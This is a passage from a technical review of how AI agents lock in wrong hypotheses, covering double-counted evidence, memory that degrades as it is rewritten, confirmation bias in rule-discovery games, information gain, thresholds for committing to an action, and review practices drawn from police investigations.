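which is a probability of 0.99, although the agent has learned nothing since Monday. The agent then rolls back the release and the errors persist (E2). This result is 16 times less likely under a leak than under either rival, so the odds fall to about 8.5 to 1, or 0.90. An agent that had not double counted would be at 0.10.

| Sessions that counted the note as new evidence | Probability of the leak before E2 | Probability of the leak after E2 |
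|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| 4 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

The agent in the last row correctly applies the full factor of 16 for the rollback, so a reviewer who checked only that step would find nothing wrong. But the agent would still need a second, independent result as strong as the rollback to make the leak less likely than not. If a session takes "cause: memory leak" as certain, the problem is worse, because no evidence can lower a probability of 1.

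The factor of three is only an illustration. In *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026) tested how models combine reports that may share a source, using 2,976 simulated problems in which each report is right 65% of the time. A common remedy for double counting is telling the model to count each source once. They found that the value of this instruction depends on how the model weighs reports without it, and that following the rule did not always coincide with giving better answers. A builder should therefore test the instruction before relying on it.

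Adding agents may not catch the error either. In an experiment described in *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that read a shared feed accepted a rumour more than half the time, whether they decided by majority vote or had a judge who could see the original material. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models adopt a wrong answer from an outside source more readily when they already find that answer plausible. A leak in a new release is the kind of cause an agent would find plausible.

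### Deleting a rule may not remove the error

Many agents also store general lessons from past work, such as "after a release, suspect a memory leak". Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a loop they call error reproduction. A wrong rule influences what the agent does, the scaffold stores a record of the run, and a model later infers the same wrong rule from that record. An agent with the leak rule, for example, would check memory after every release and often find it high, because many faults raise memory use. Deleting the rule would leave those records in place, so a model could infer it from them again.

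Wang and colleagues compared four kinds of memory on household, shopping and science tasks in simulated text environments, using three open models. Each agent went through ten rounds of 50 practice tasks before the researchers tested it on new ones.

| What the agent keeps | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Records of past runs | 53.5% |
| Rules and summaries inferred from those runs | 49.0% |
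| Both | 49.3% |
| Records only, with temporary guidance written for each task when useful and then discarded | 59.9% |

The temporary-guidance agent also learned from past results whether to write guidance and what kind, so discarding the guidance may not explain its whole lead. A closer comparison is with a version that stored the guidance for later tasks instead of discarding it. Its success was lower in all four settings tested, by 3.3 to 28.0 points.

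The evidence for the loop itself is weaker. Wang and colleagues flagged a rule if agents succeeded at least five percentage points less often on tasks where they retrieved it than on tasks where they didn't. In most of the six settings, rules inferred from runs that had used a flagged rule were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. Wang and colleagues stress that this is only an association. If agents retrieve certain rules mainly for hard tasks, those rules and their successors will both look harmful even if neither contains an error.

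Correct rules can also be worth keeping. In a separate test on 30 tasks, they raised the success rate from 23.0% to 40.0%, while deliberately wrong rules lowered it to 20.0%.

### Memory that a model keeps rewriting

An agent can write bad notes even from accurate experience. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.4 keep notes on abstract grid puzzles and gave it the correct solutions. On 33 puzzles that it could solve without notes, its average success rate was 58.5% without notes, 55.1% after one pass of note-taking and 38.5% after ten.

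The researchers then restricted what the model could see or change at each update, to find out which part of the process did the damage:

| How the model updates its notes | Accuracy after 400 puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrites them freely | 43.2% |
| Adds notes but never edits or deletes | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes notes but never edits | 64.0% |
| Adds notes without seeing the earlier ones | 70.0% |
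| Makes no notes and keeps the original solutions | 76.6% |

Forbidding the agent from editing or deleting notes gained 6.8 points, which is within one standard deviation across repeated runs of the default method. Forbidding only editing gained 20.8 points. When the agent could only add notes, hiding the earlier ones gained a further 20 points, which suggests that old conclusions anchor new ones.

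But the benefit of hiding notes disappeared when the model updated its memory after every eight puzzles instead of every one. Accuracy was 52% to 56% with the earlier notes hidden and 58% to 60% with them visible. The model also couldn't avoid repeating notes it couldn't see, so the store grew to almost five times as many entries before overrunning the context window. Zhang and colleagues therefore regard hiding notes as a way to diagnose the problem rather than a design to deploy.

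The decline also occurred in newer models. When agents built on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro had full control of their memory, all four improved at first and then fell 10 to 22 points from their peaks. Claude Sonnet 5 still ended above its level without memory, but GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended below theirs.

These puzzles test reusable lessons, whereas an outage agent mainly has to remember evidence about one fault. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to the agent's task in *When Errors Become Memories*, though with small models of 7 billion parameters. They inserted one false statement into the third turn of a 15-turn conversation and followed it through the model's memory and the user's next questions. The error usually disappeared from ordinary answers before it disappeared from memory, and a direct question could still bring it out. An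 agent that has stopped mentioning the leak may therefore still have it in its notes.

In a repair test on one of the models, restoring the correct memory removed 70.2% of the remaining error, restoring the conversation removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%. Someone who corrects an agent's notes should therefore also correct the task description and current plan if either is still based on the assumption of a leak.

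Xiao and colleagues found that an error persisted longer in memory that stored each exchange separately than in memory the model kept rewriting. The stored exchange included the assistant's false statement, so this result doesn't show that keeping raw observations is harmful. A full log of an agent's reasoning has the same weakness as the stored exchange, because it contains all the agent's old guesses.

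### When beliefs change too easily

Keeping everything in context is also risky, because a model's beliefs can shift as text accumulates, even without good evidence. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models the same questions before and after various activities. GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions after ten rounds of debate with another model. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts. Models that did their own research changed fewer of their answers, from 1.7% (GPT-5) to 10.8% (Grok 4).

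These questions mostly have no agreed answers, so a change of position isn't necessarily an overreaction. Geng and colleagues tested whether particular passages were responsible by blanking out up to 200 of the sentences most closely related to each question. In this smaller test, conservative texts shifted 90.0% of Grok 4's answers when left intact and at least 83.3% with those sentences blanked out. The general slant of a text may therefore matter more than any specific argument, although the method could have missed relevant sentences. An agent reading server logs probably resembles the research condition most closely, but one that argues with a reviewer for hours is more like the debaters.

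Compaction can also make an agent reopen questions it has already settled. *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) describes coding agents that had worked out how to modify a program's internals and resolved their doubts about doing so. Their summaries left out how they had resolved those doubts. Some of the agents then raised the same doubts again, and some came to believe, falsely, that the change was impossible. Similarly, an agent that starts Thursday's session with no record of the failed rollback might return to the leak hypothesis and count this as keeping an open mind.

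### What to carry forward

A better note on Monday evening would have been: "Leak 0.63, disk 0.28, switch 0.09. High memory use fits all three. Rollback not yet tried." This is barely longer than the bad note. The full hypothesis record can stay in a file.

The results for stored records and original solutions support **keeping raw observations apart from inferences**, though only in games and puzzles. This takes more storage, and the agent has to search the raw logs for what it needs. A scaffold can also check summaries for unsupported entries. Min and Chen tested a program that deletes any entry without a source, and the share of tasks solved in all three runs rose by 2.1% to 8.9%. The program makes one extra call to a checking model per compaction. But it accepts the previous summary as a source, so a guess that gets through once counts as supported from then on. It would also delete untested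 rival hypotheses, so it suits the list of observations but not the hypothesis record.

An agent should store its beliefs as probabilities, together with the evidence behind them. *Belief Memory* (2026) gives the example of an agent that sees a few timeouts, records "API X failed", and avoids that service in later sessions, so it never sees the service working. The paper proposes storing several candidate explanations with probabilities, which improved results in tests. The evidence matters because a 10% failure rate could mean 2 disks out of 20 or 200 out of 2,000. If five of the next ten disks fail, the pooled rate rises to 23% in the first case and stays at about 10% in the second. In *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026), models that had the old counts added the new ones to them in at least 94% of traces, although they sometimes miscounted.

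All this takes few tokens, but it can make a rough guess look precise. Source labels can also mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that a claimed source changes how much weight a model gives to evidence even when nothing confirms the claim, so a label should point to a file the agent can open.

Notes passed between sessions should include rejected hypotheses and the reasons for rejecting them. One line is usually enough, such as "Leak 0.10: errors continued after rollback; deployment log not checked." This makes the note slightly longer and could distract the agent. The coding agents' reopening of settled questions is a good reason to keep this record, but none of these studies tested the practice separately.

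**An agent can periodically re-derive its conclusion from the stored observations.** In a fresh session, it reads the observations without the earlier conclusion and estimates the probabilities again. In the double-counting example, it would get about 0.63 instead of 0.99, which would reveal the error. This requires rereading all the evidence, so it makes most sense before an expensive or irreversible step. In the closest test, Wang and colleagues had agents write temporary guidance afresh from past records, and this design needed the fewest model calls on average of the four. None of these studies tested re-derivation on a diagnosis, and the mixed results from hiding old notes suggest that re-deriving too often, or without comparing the result with the old conclusion, could waste work.

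Re-derivation also can't make up for evidence the agent never collected. If the agent has looked only at memory graphs in every session so far, it will still favour the leak hypothesis in a fresh session.

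## Choosing tests that could prove the hypothesis wrong

An agent that has looked only at memory graphs needs a different kind of check, but its leading hypothesis also influences which checks it thinks of. Psychologists have studied this problem since 1960 with a number game, and researchers have recently tested language models on versions of it.

### The 2-4-6 task

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. To find it, each student wrote down other sets of three numbers, with a reason for each, and Wason said whether each set fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

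Most students thought of something more specific, such as "numbers increasing by two", and tried sets like 8, 10, 12. Every set that increases by two also increases, so the answer was always yes. Six students got the rule right on their first announcement, 22 got it wrong, and one announced nothing. The 22 had tried fewer than four sets on average, compared with eight for the six who were right.

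For each student, Wason also divided the number of sets that conflicted with the student's stated reasons by the number that agreed with them. This ratio averaged 1.79 for the six successful students and 0.24 for the 22 others, 15 of whom never tried a conflicting set. One successful student started with even numbers at equal intervals but later tried 1, 17, 23. The "yes" to that set showed that the rule required neither even numbers nor equal intervals.

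Students did not always drop a rule after learning it was wrong. More than half of the sets they tried immediately afterwards still fitted the rejected rule, and three students announced the same rule again in different words. An agent can do this too, and the fixed identifiers in its hypothesis record would reveal it.

### When testing the expected case works

Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, object that Wason's task makes a reasonable strategy look foolish. They distinguish a positive test, which tries a case that should fit the guess, from a negative test, which tries a case that shouldn't. Either can disprove a guess, depending on how the guess relates to the true rule. Suppose the guess is "increasing by two":

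| True rule | Positive tests | Negative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Any increasing numbers (broader than the guess) | Always get a "yes", so they can't expose the error | 2, 4, 7 gets a "yes", which disproves the guess |
| Consecutive even numbers (narrower than the guess) | 1, 3, 5 gets a "no", which disproves the guess | Always get a "no", so they can't expose the error |

An investigator usually doesn't know which row applies. Klayman and Ha show that positive tests are more likely to disprove a guess when what it explains is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. Suppose 10 of 1,000 servers are failing, and an agent guesses that the cause is a driver installed on 10 servers, six of which are failing. If the agent picks a server with the driver, there is a 40% chance that it is healthy, which would show that the driver isn't enough to cause a failure. If it picks a server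 without the driver, the chance of finding one of the other four failing servers is 4 in 990, or 0.4%.

The agent could also start from the failing servers and check whether they have the driver. This has a 40% chance of finding a failure without the driver, which would show that something else can cause failures too. Klayman and Ha advise looking wherever the guess is most likely to turn out wrong, whether or not the test is a negative one.

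### Language models in the number game

Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Falsify*, tested eleven model setups, including three sizes of Qwen3 that each ran with and without thinking mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each game began with three numbers that fitted four possible rules. For example, −9, 55, −71 are all odd, have mixed signs, include a multiple of three and have the largest number in the middle. On each of up to 45 turns, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. It received no feedback on the guess. A game counted as a success if the model stated the right rule at any point.

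All eleven models proposed more sets that were compatible with their guess than incompatible with it. The ratio of incompatible to compatible sets ranged from 0.14 to 0.72. Success rates ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking mode to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Models with higher ratios tended to succeed more often, both among those that used thinking mode and among those that didn't.

A model might also succeed because the hidden rules happen to be ones it thinks of easily. To check this, Jhaveri and colleagues gave three Qwen3 models a list of candidate rules and told them that each was equally likely. The ratio still correlated with success, though modestly (0.34).

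They then tried two prompts based on experiments with people. Think-in-Opposites tells the model to pick a feature of the example and test a set that is opposite in that respect. Dual-Goal tells the model to find two complementary rules, one for sets called DAX and one for all other sets, called MED. Klayman and Ha note that people given two named rules ran even fewer negative tests than usual but did better, because they ran positive tests of both rules.

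| Average success | Ordinary prompt | Think-in-Opposites | Dual-Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six models with thinking mode | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Five models without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

Jhaveri and colleagues report that average success rose from 42% to 56%, but those figures match the results only for models with thinking mode. Dual-Goal lowered success for the others. Without thinking mode, Qwen3-32B found 10% of the rules under Dual-Goal, all with its first guess, before testing anything.

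Some of the improvement may come from extra reasoning, since most of the thinking models wrote more under these prompts. But QwQ-32B wrote less under Think-in-Opposites, and its success rate still rose from 50% to 59%.

Turning on thinking mode raised success without reducing the bias. For Qwen3-32B, success rose from 33% to 41% while the ratio fell from 0.50 to 0.14, and the two smaller Qwen3 models showed the same pattern. The models may have generated better rules or made better use of the answers they got. Either way, a builder can't assume that a model that reasons at length will also look for evidence against its hypothesis.

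### Training the habit into a model

An agent may lose or ignore an instruction during a long run, so Jhaveri and colleagues also tried to train the better habit into the models. They had a model play 1,600 games with the Think-in-Opposites prompt and kept its reasoning and proposed numbers from every turn, including turns from games it lost. They then trained a model to produce the same responses to prompts without the Think-in-Opposites instruction. The training covered the choice of tests but not the guesses.

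Qwen3-32B's success on new rules rose from 41% to 64%, slightly above the 61% it reached with the prompt. Qwen3-8B improved from 21% to 35% when it learned from its own games, a gain just short of statistical significance. It reached 59% when it learned from the larger model's games. Part of that improvement came from having a better teacher, because learning from games the larger model played with the ordinary prompt also raised Qwen3-8B's success, to 44%.

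Jhaveri and colleagues then tested the trained models on two other kinds of task. One was the Blicket test, in which a machine turns on depending on which objects are on it, and the model has to work out which objects matter and how they combine. Qwen3-32B's score rose from 57% to 77%, still below the 86% it reached with a suitable prompt. Qwen3-8B's score hardly changed (32% to 34%).

The other task was to correct wrong answers to difficult mathematics problems, with up to five more attempts. The final accuracy of Qwen3-8B, the smaller model, rose from 33% to 60% on one set of problems and from 30% to 40% on another, while Qwen3-32B's gains were small and not significant. Neither model improved significantly on both new tasks after learning from its own games, so it is too early to call this a general habit. The researchers also told the models when their answers were wrong, and an agent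 working on an outage rarely gets such feedback.

### FalsifyBench

Some of Jhaveri and colleagues' hidden rules were narrow, such as "all cube numbers", and for these, positive tests can be the right choice. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) removed most of this ambiguity with 100 games in which the first guess would usually be too narrow. For example, the model might see three vertebrates, including a pocketed bat, when the hidden rule was "animals". It then had 20 turns to test other sets of three things or guess the rule.

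The best of the 12 models, GPT-5.2-Chat, found 75% of the rules, and only 27% of its tests were positive. Among models without special training in reasoning, 66% to 82% of tests were positive, and the best of them found 41% of the rules. Across all the models, the share of positive tests correlated with success at −0.78. According to another model's labels, nearly every model's guesses were too narrow on more than half of its test turns, so negative tests were usually the right choice.

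Both studies found that models which mostly test what they expect discover fewer rules. Their findings on reasoning differ, since the stronger reasoning models in FalsifyBench did run more negative tests. But Bertolazzi and colleagues compared different models, which differ in many other ways, while Jhaveri and colleagues switched thinking mode on and off in the same Qwen models. The second comparison is better evidence about the effect of thinking mode, at least for those models.

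Poor hypotheses also contributed to failure. In 92% of its failed games, GPT-5.2-Chat proposed at least one rule about the words themselves, such as their first letter. Better tests can rule out such a rule, but the model still has to propose the correct one.

In Wason's task, one contrary answer is enough to reject a rule because the feedback is always correct. Evidence during an outage is less reliable, so an agent that learned from such games to drop a hypothesis after one contrary result would sometimes drop it too soon.

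### How much a check should tell the agent

Expected information gain measures how much a check should reduce uncertainty, averaged over its possible results. The statistician Dennis Lindley proposed it in 1956. Uncertainty here means entropy, measured in bits:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

The sum runs over the hypotheses, and p is the probability of each. H is zero when one hypothesis is certain, and highest when all are equally probable. The expected gain from a check is

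current H − Σ P(result) × H after that result

where the sum runs over the possible results.

Suppose the agent has seen only the high memory use on one server (E1). It gives the leak a probability of 0.63, the disk 0.28 and the switch 0.09, so the entropy H is 1.254 bits. It could now roll back the release or look at memory use on a second server. As before, errors would persist after the rollback with probability 0.05 if the leak is the cause and 0.8 if it is the disk or the switch. Memory use on the second server would be high with probability 0.95 whichever of the three is the cause, because requests pile up there too.

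| Check and result | Chance of this result | Leak, disk, switch afterwards | H afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback: errors persist | 33% | 0.10, 0.68, 0.23 | 1.188 |
| Rollback: errors stop | 67% | 0.89, 0.08, 0.03 | 0.593 |
| Second server: high memory | 95% | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 1.254 |
| Second server: normal memory | 5% | 0.63, 0.28, 0.09 | 1.254 |

After the rollback, H should average 0.789 bits, so the expected gain is 0.465 bits. The expected gain from the second server is exactly zero.

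An agent that favours the leak may still prefer to look at the second server, because its hypothesis predicts high memory there and finding it, which is almost certain, will look like support. But the rival hypotheses predict high memory just as strongly, so the agent would learn nothing about the cause from either result. The calculation lets an agent skip this kind of test, whereas ACH drops the evidence from the matrix afterwards.

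The time a test takes also matters. Reading the disk log has an expected gain of only 0.158 bits, using the probabilities given earlier for disk delays. But if reading the log takes two minutes and the rollback takes thirty, the log offers about five times as much information per minute, so the agent should probably read it first.

Lock-in can also distort the probabilities the agent uses in this calculation. If the agent is already convinced that a leak would survive a rollback, it may enter 0.8 for the leak as well. The expected gain from the rollback then falls to zero, and the agent never tries it. If the agent treats the leak as certain, the expected gain from every check falls to zero. A reviewer should look at the probabilities behind the checks an agent skipped.

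An agent can also look for disagreement between its hypotheses without calculating the gain. *EvoSCM* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps several causal models, picks the experiment on which their predictions differ most, and records each prediction before running it. With GPT-5.5, the system discovered unfamiliar physical laws in 56% of single attempts, compared with 7% for a basic agent, and used about a quarter fewer experiments. It also revised its models and checked them against all earlier results, so the improvement can't be attributed to the choice of experiments alone.

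### Deciding in advance what would count against it

An agent can choose a good test and still explain away the result. *EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system that writes each hypothesis as a testable claim that a certain action, under a certain condition, will have a certain observable result. Before an experiment, the system specifies which results would support the claim and which would count against it.

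After a test, the system records the result as supporting, contradicting or inconclusive. A test is inconclusive if the required condition did not hold or the result was unclear, and it then counts neither for nor against the claim. For example, a rollback that missed half the servers would be inconclusive, and the agent would have to repeat it properly before counting it as evidence against the leak hypothesis. When there are rival hypotheses, the system compares the result with the prediction made beforehand for each one. A result that matches all the predictions does not support any of the hypotheses.

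EvoBelief also limits which experiments the agent may run. At least two plausible results must lead to different next actions, the agent must be able to carry out the test, and the answer must not already be available from an established rule or information in view. This is stricter than requiring a test to be informative. If engineers would move a database to a spare machine on another switch whether the disk or the switch was faulty, a test to find out which had failed would be informative but wouldn't change what they did next.

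Wang and colleagues tested the system in four simulated environments. The comparison agent in the first three rows below used the same model and made the same kind of predictions but did not act on learned rules.

| Environment | Ran its own experiments? | Comparison agent | EvoBelief |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, household tasks (GPT-5.4) | No | 45% | 76% |
| ScienceWorld, laboratory tasks (GPT-5.4) | Yes | 53% | 71% |
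| MiniGrid, where the key to a door changes without warning (Claude Haiku 4.5) | Yes | 1% | 70% |
| DiscoveryWorld's Reactor Lab, normal difficulty (GPT-5.4) | Yes | 0% for each of three other agents | 83% |

In the Reactor Lab, the agent had to work out a numerical law from its own measurements and use it to tune a reactor. At the harder level, it completed 58% of tasks and the other agents again completed none. In a second DiscoveryWorld task, about plant nutrients, EvoBelief completed 75% of the normal tasks and 83% of the harder ones, against 50% and 75% for the best alternatives. With only twelve tasks at each level, those leads could be due to chance.

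The household result provides little evidence about choosing tests, because the agent learned only from what happened during ordinary work. MiniGrid provides better evidence. When Wang and colleagues removed the experiments, the agent did no better than one relying on the model's original assumptions. This shows that experiments were necessary in that environment, but it doesn't show how much the admission rules helped, because no version ran experiments without those rules.

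An agent can also make mistakes safely in these environments. On a live service, even an informative rollback could interrupt customers or lose data. Wang and colleagues suggest that experiments with costly or irreversible effects should have explicit risk limits or need a person's approval.

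## Deciding when to commit, what reopens the question and who reviews it

Every test takes time, so at some point the agent has to act on its leading hypothesis. Committing means doing something that would be wasteful or harmful if the hypothesis were wrong, such as replacing a disk or sending out a report. Acting adds no evidence, so if the agent put the probability of a faulty disk at 0.88 before ordering a new one, the hypothesis record should still show 0.88 afterwards.

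### A threshold for acting

Suppose replacing the disk takes ten hours, and all ten are wasted if the disk is healthy. A one-hour check would settle whether the disk is at fault. Let p be the probability that it is, W the hours a wrong repair wastes, and C the hours the check takes. An agent that acts at once wastes (1 − p) × W hours on average, and an agent that checks first spends C hours whatever the result. Acting at once is better when

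(1 − p) × W < C

which is the same as

p > 1 − C/W

With W = 10 and C = 1, the threshold is 0.9. At 0.88, acting at once would waste 1.2 hours on average, so the agent should run the one-hour check first. At 0.92, the average waste falls to 0.8 hours, which is less than the check would take, so the agent should go ahead.

The threshold rises with the stakes and falls when a step is easy to undo:

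| Step | Hours wasted if the disk is healthy | Act without the check above |
|---|---|---|
| Move the database to a spare machine, and back again if that doesn't help | 2 | 0.50 |
| Replace the disk | 10 | 0.90 |
| Replace every disk of the same model | 100 | 0.99 |
| Wipe the disk without a backup | 1,000 | 0.999 |

At 0.88, the agent can therefore move the database straight away but should not wipe anything. It can also lower the threshold for a step by making it easier to undo, for example by taking a backup first.

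The formula assumes that p is sound. An agent that has counted one sensor three times may reach 0.99 and pass almost any threshold.

*Analytic Abduction* (Pareschi, 2026) also sets the threshold according to the stakes. A hypothesis below the threshold stays active but suspended, and the system reports the competing explanations and the evidence that would decide between them. This would help an engineer who must act before the answer is clear. Pareschi adds that in a security investigation an attacker may plant misleading signs, so the attacker can exploit an early commitment. The paper supports the proposal with worked examples. Its scores are based on how similar two texts are in meaning and are not probabilities, so a builder could not use them in the formula above.

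### Conditions for reopening the question

The hypothesis record already lists what would change the ranking, such as errors that continue after someone replaces the disk. To serve as a reopening condition, that entry must include a specific observation and a time limit, such as "any burst of timeouts within two hours of the replacement". A program should check for it, because the agent may be working on another task by then.

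Suppose such a burst has probability 0.05 if the disk was the cause and 0.95 if the leak or the switch was. If the burst occurs, the disk's probability falls from 0.88 to 0.28 and the switch takes the lead at 0.51, which is clearly enough to reopen the question. A single timeout that is only twice as likely under the other causes would lower the disk's probability to 0.79, which is not enough to reopen it.

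When evidence arrives partway through a repair, the agent should stop and check only if p is below 1 − C/R, where R is the number of hours left. With four hours left, the threshold is 0.75, so an agent at 0.79 should carry on, even though it should not have started the repair at 0.79. The six hours already spent do not affect the threshold, so carrying on is not escalation of commitment, though it may look that way to an observer. This reasoning fails if the last step is the dangerous one, such as wiping the old disk, so that step needs its own threshold.

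When an agent reopens the question, it also has to revisit the work it based on the old answer. After settling on the disk as the cause, it might draft an incident report, plan to replace similar disks elsewhere and conclude that the switch is healthy because the disk explains the errors. If the disk turns out to be fine, all three lose that support. The recorded times of the disk delays remain valid because they are observations, and the conclusion about the switch still holds if the agent also tested the switch directly.

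Jon Doyle's *A Truth Maintenance System* (1979) described a program for this kind of bookkeeping. It stored the reasons for each belief and, when a reason failed, withdrew the beliefs that had no other support. Such programs did not predict which beliefs would be risky to adopt.

### DeepRewind

*DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) combines dependency tracking with a check before each commitment. It adds both to Open Deep Research, an open-source agent that searches the web and writes reports with citations.

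DeepRewind keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, assumptions, commitments, plans and pieces of draft. Links show which items support, contradict or depend on others. The model that predicts changes to the graph cannot create or alter sources or evidence, and retracted items stay in the record with a label.

Before the agent accepts a conclusion, GPT-4o predicts how doing so would change the graph. The software then calculates an irreversibility score, which is the average of three numbers between 0 and 1:

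- **Narrowing** is how far the commitment would reduce the entropy across the rival hypotheses, as a share of the maximum.
- **Information loss** is the share of the evidence, weighted by reliability and strength, that contradicts the claim.
- **Recovery cost** grows with the number of later items the agent would have to withdraw or redo, and reaches 1 at seven items.

The software multiplies this score by the chance that later research would fail to expose a mistake, and blocks the commitment if the result is above 0.35. Suppose the three numbers are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, which average 0.6. If later research has a 50% chance of exposing a mistake, the result is 0.30 and the agent may commit. If the chance is 20%, the result is 0.48 and the agent has to wait. The software also blocks commitment to any claim with substantial evidence on both sides and a belief close to one half.

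In one example, the agent was about to conclude that renewable power with storage should be the world's default route to clean electricity. That hypothesis stood at 0.62, against 0.38 for a mix that included nuclear power. DeepRewind recommended waiting and searching for evidence about reliability in extreme weather.

An agent that has never looked for contrary evidence has an information loss of zero, so the score makes its claim look safer than one the agent has tested thoroughly. This weakness matters for lock-in. Abaskohi and colleagues saw a similar problem in failed runs, where reliable but incomplete evidence let the agent commit before it had explored the alternatives.

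Each accepted commitment also has a reopening condition, which is met when strong contrary evidence arrives from a reliable source and belief in the claim falls below 0.5. Requiring both gives some protection against overreacting to one odd result. When the condition is met, the software rolls back the commitment by withdrawing it, marking dependent plans and drafts as out of date, and keeping any finding that has independent support.

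Abaskohi and colleagues tested four models on two sets of 100 research tasks. Recall, the share of the reference findings that a report contained, rose by 3.6 points on average, and precision rose by 3.1 points. Each task took 14% longer. With GPT-4o, the share of accepted commitments that later evidence invalidated fell from 31.7% to 13.1%.

In some runs, the agents had to start from the least plausible of five rival beliefs. Later evidence invalidated 46.4% of the unmodified agent's accepted commitments, compared with 20.2% of DeepRewind's. On one set of tasks, the bad start lowered the unmodified agent's recall by 3.3 points and DeepRewind's by 1.7.

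By removing parts of the system, they showed that most of the benefit came from blocking commitments:

| Version, with GPT-4o | Recall on DRBench, one of the two task sets | Commitments later invalidated |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified agent | 16.2% | 31.7% |
| Graph only | 16.3% | 31.5% |
| Graph and predictions, with no blocking or rollback | 16.5% | 30.9% |
| Rollback without blocking | 17.8% | 31.2% |
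| Blocking without rollback | 19.0% | 14.5% |
| Full system | 19.6% | 13.1% |

Keeping a graph had almost no effect until the software used it to stop or undo something, so adding only a hypothesis record may not change how an agent behaves.

The 59% figure probably overstates the benefit. A commitment counted as premature only if strong evidence against it appeared later in the same run, so a wrong conclusion that the agent never questioned did not count. Committing later also leaves less time for contrary evidence to appear, which lowers the number of commitments counted as premature even if the agent's conclusions are no better. The gain in recall does not have this problem.

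Nobody has checked whether DeepRewind's predictions are correct, because the tasks don't record how a research graph would have changed or how hard a mistake would have been to undo. The results show that the whole system helped, but not that its irreversibility scores are accurate. Abaskohi and colleagues also tried only a few settings and reported the best one.

These gains don't necessarily contradict the earlier finding that the scaffold explained little of agents' success, because neither scaffold in that study could block a commitment. The gains in recall are also small compared with the effect of changing the model. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.4 in the unmodified agent raised recall on DRBench from 16.2% to 36.5%, about six times the gain from adding DeepRewind to GPT-4o. A scaffold can more than halve one kind of fault and still change the final score by only a few points, because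 reports miss findings for many other reasons.

### Review in police work

DeepRewind relies on a model's judgement of its own research. The police have tried bringing in someone from outside the investigation instead.

In 2006, the Dutch police introduced critical review, in which an outside officer challenges the investigating team. An official inquiry had named tunnel vision as one of the main causes of the wrongful conviction in the Schiedam Park murder case. Salet and Terpstra (2013), in *Tegenspraak bij de politie*, analysed 26 reviews and interviewed police representatives. The reviews had concrete but usually limited effects on investigations. Salet and Terpstra still recommended keeping the scheme, although it used scarce police time.

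They describe a dilemma for reviewers over how closely to work with the team, since a reviewer who works closely with it may come to share its tunnel vision. Hill and O'Neill, in *Reviewing the situation*, report from the same research that most reviewers kept their distance for this reason. The reviewers had no standard way of working, and few acted as true contrarians.

Liedenbaum, de Poot and colleagues report in *Focus in de opsporing* that the practice had become rare by 2015. Two of the three police units they studied used it only in exceptional cases, and three prosecution offices hardly used it at all. Liedenbaum and colleagues could not say whether the wider package of Dutch reforms had reduced tunnel vision, because nobody had measured it beforehand. But detectives and prosecutors said the reforms had made decisions slow, and that teams sometimes kept an investigation too broad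 for too long for fear of committing to the wrong theory.

Prosecutors preferred a panel of uninvolved colleagues they could bring difficult decisions to. But the panel depended largely on prosecutors to come forward, and not all of them did. A prosecutor who has settled on a suspect may not see the decision as difficult. An agent has the same problem if it calls for review only when it is unsure, so the scaffold should start the review.

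The right time to review an agent's hypothesis is just before the agent commits to it, even if the investigation seems to be going well. Hill and O'Neill interviewed 16 people about the London police's reviews of homicides that remain unsolved after 28 days. The interviewees thought reviews were necessary in principle, but that the current ones gave lead investigators little or no direct help. Some investigators ignored the recommendations. One of the two researchers was a senior officer in the same command, which may have affected what people said. The reviews have a larger flaw as a way to prevent lock-in, which is that they skip cases that appear solved, including those where a team quickly charged the wrong person.

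### Like-minded and mixed groups

Reviewers' existing beliefs also affect whether they help. *Assisting People to Become Independent Learners in the Analysis of Intelligence* (Pirolli, 2006) reports an experiment with a shared, computer-based version of ACH. The 27 participants investigated the USS Iowa explosion, the case Cheikes and colleagues had used. Each had a role, such as Navy expert, and saw early evidence that favoured one of three causes. By the end, the evidence supported all three about equally, so an unbiased reader would have given each one 33%.

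Some participants worked alone, some in groups of three whose members leaned the same way, and some in groups of three whose members leaned differently. Group members could see each other's matrices and send messages.

| Arrangement | Belief in the favoured cause after the first round | Belief at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded groups | 57% | 72% |
| Mixed groups | 56% | 47% |
| Alone | 62% | 41% |

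Bias grew in the like-minded groups and shrank in the other two arrangements, a result that Convertino, Billman and colleagues later published in the journal article *The CACHE Study* (2008). The like-minded groups also gave the most extra weight to evidence for the cause they favoured.

There were only three groups of each kind, and members of a group influence one another, so the evidence is weaker than it would be from 27 independent participants. The shared leaning may also not explain the whole difference, because members of like-minded groups had access to similar evidence in the middle of the task, while members of mixed groups had different evidence. Mixed groups did no better than people working alone, and they felt more pressed for time. This suggests that reading balanced evidence reduced the bias, and that discussion added little even when members disagreed.

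### Review by other agents

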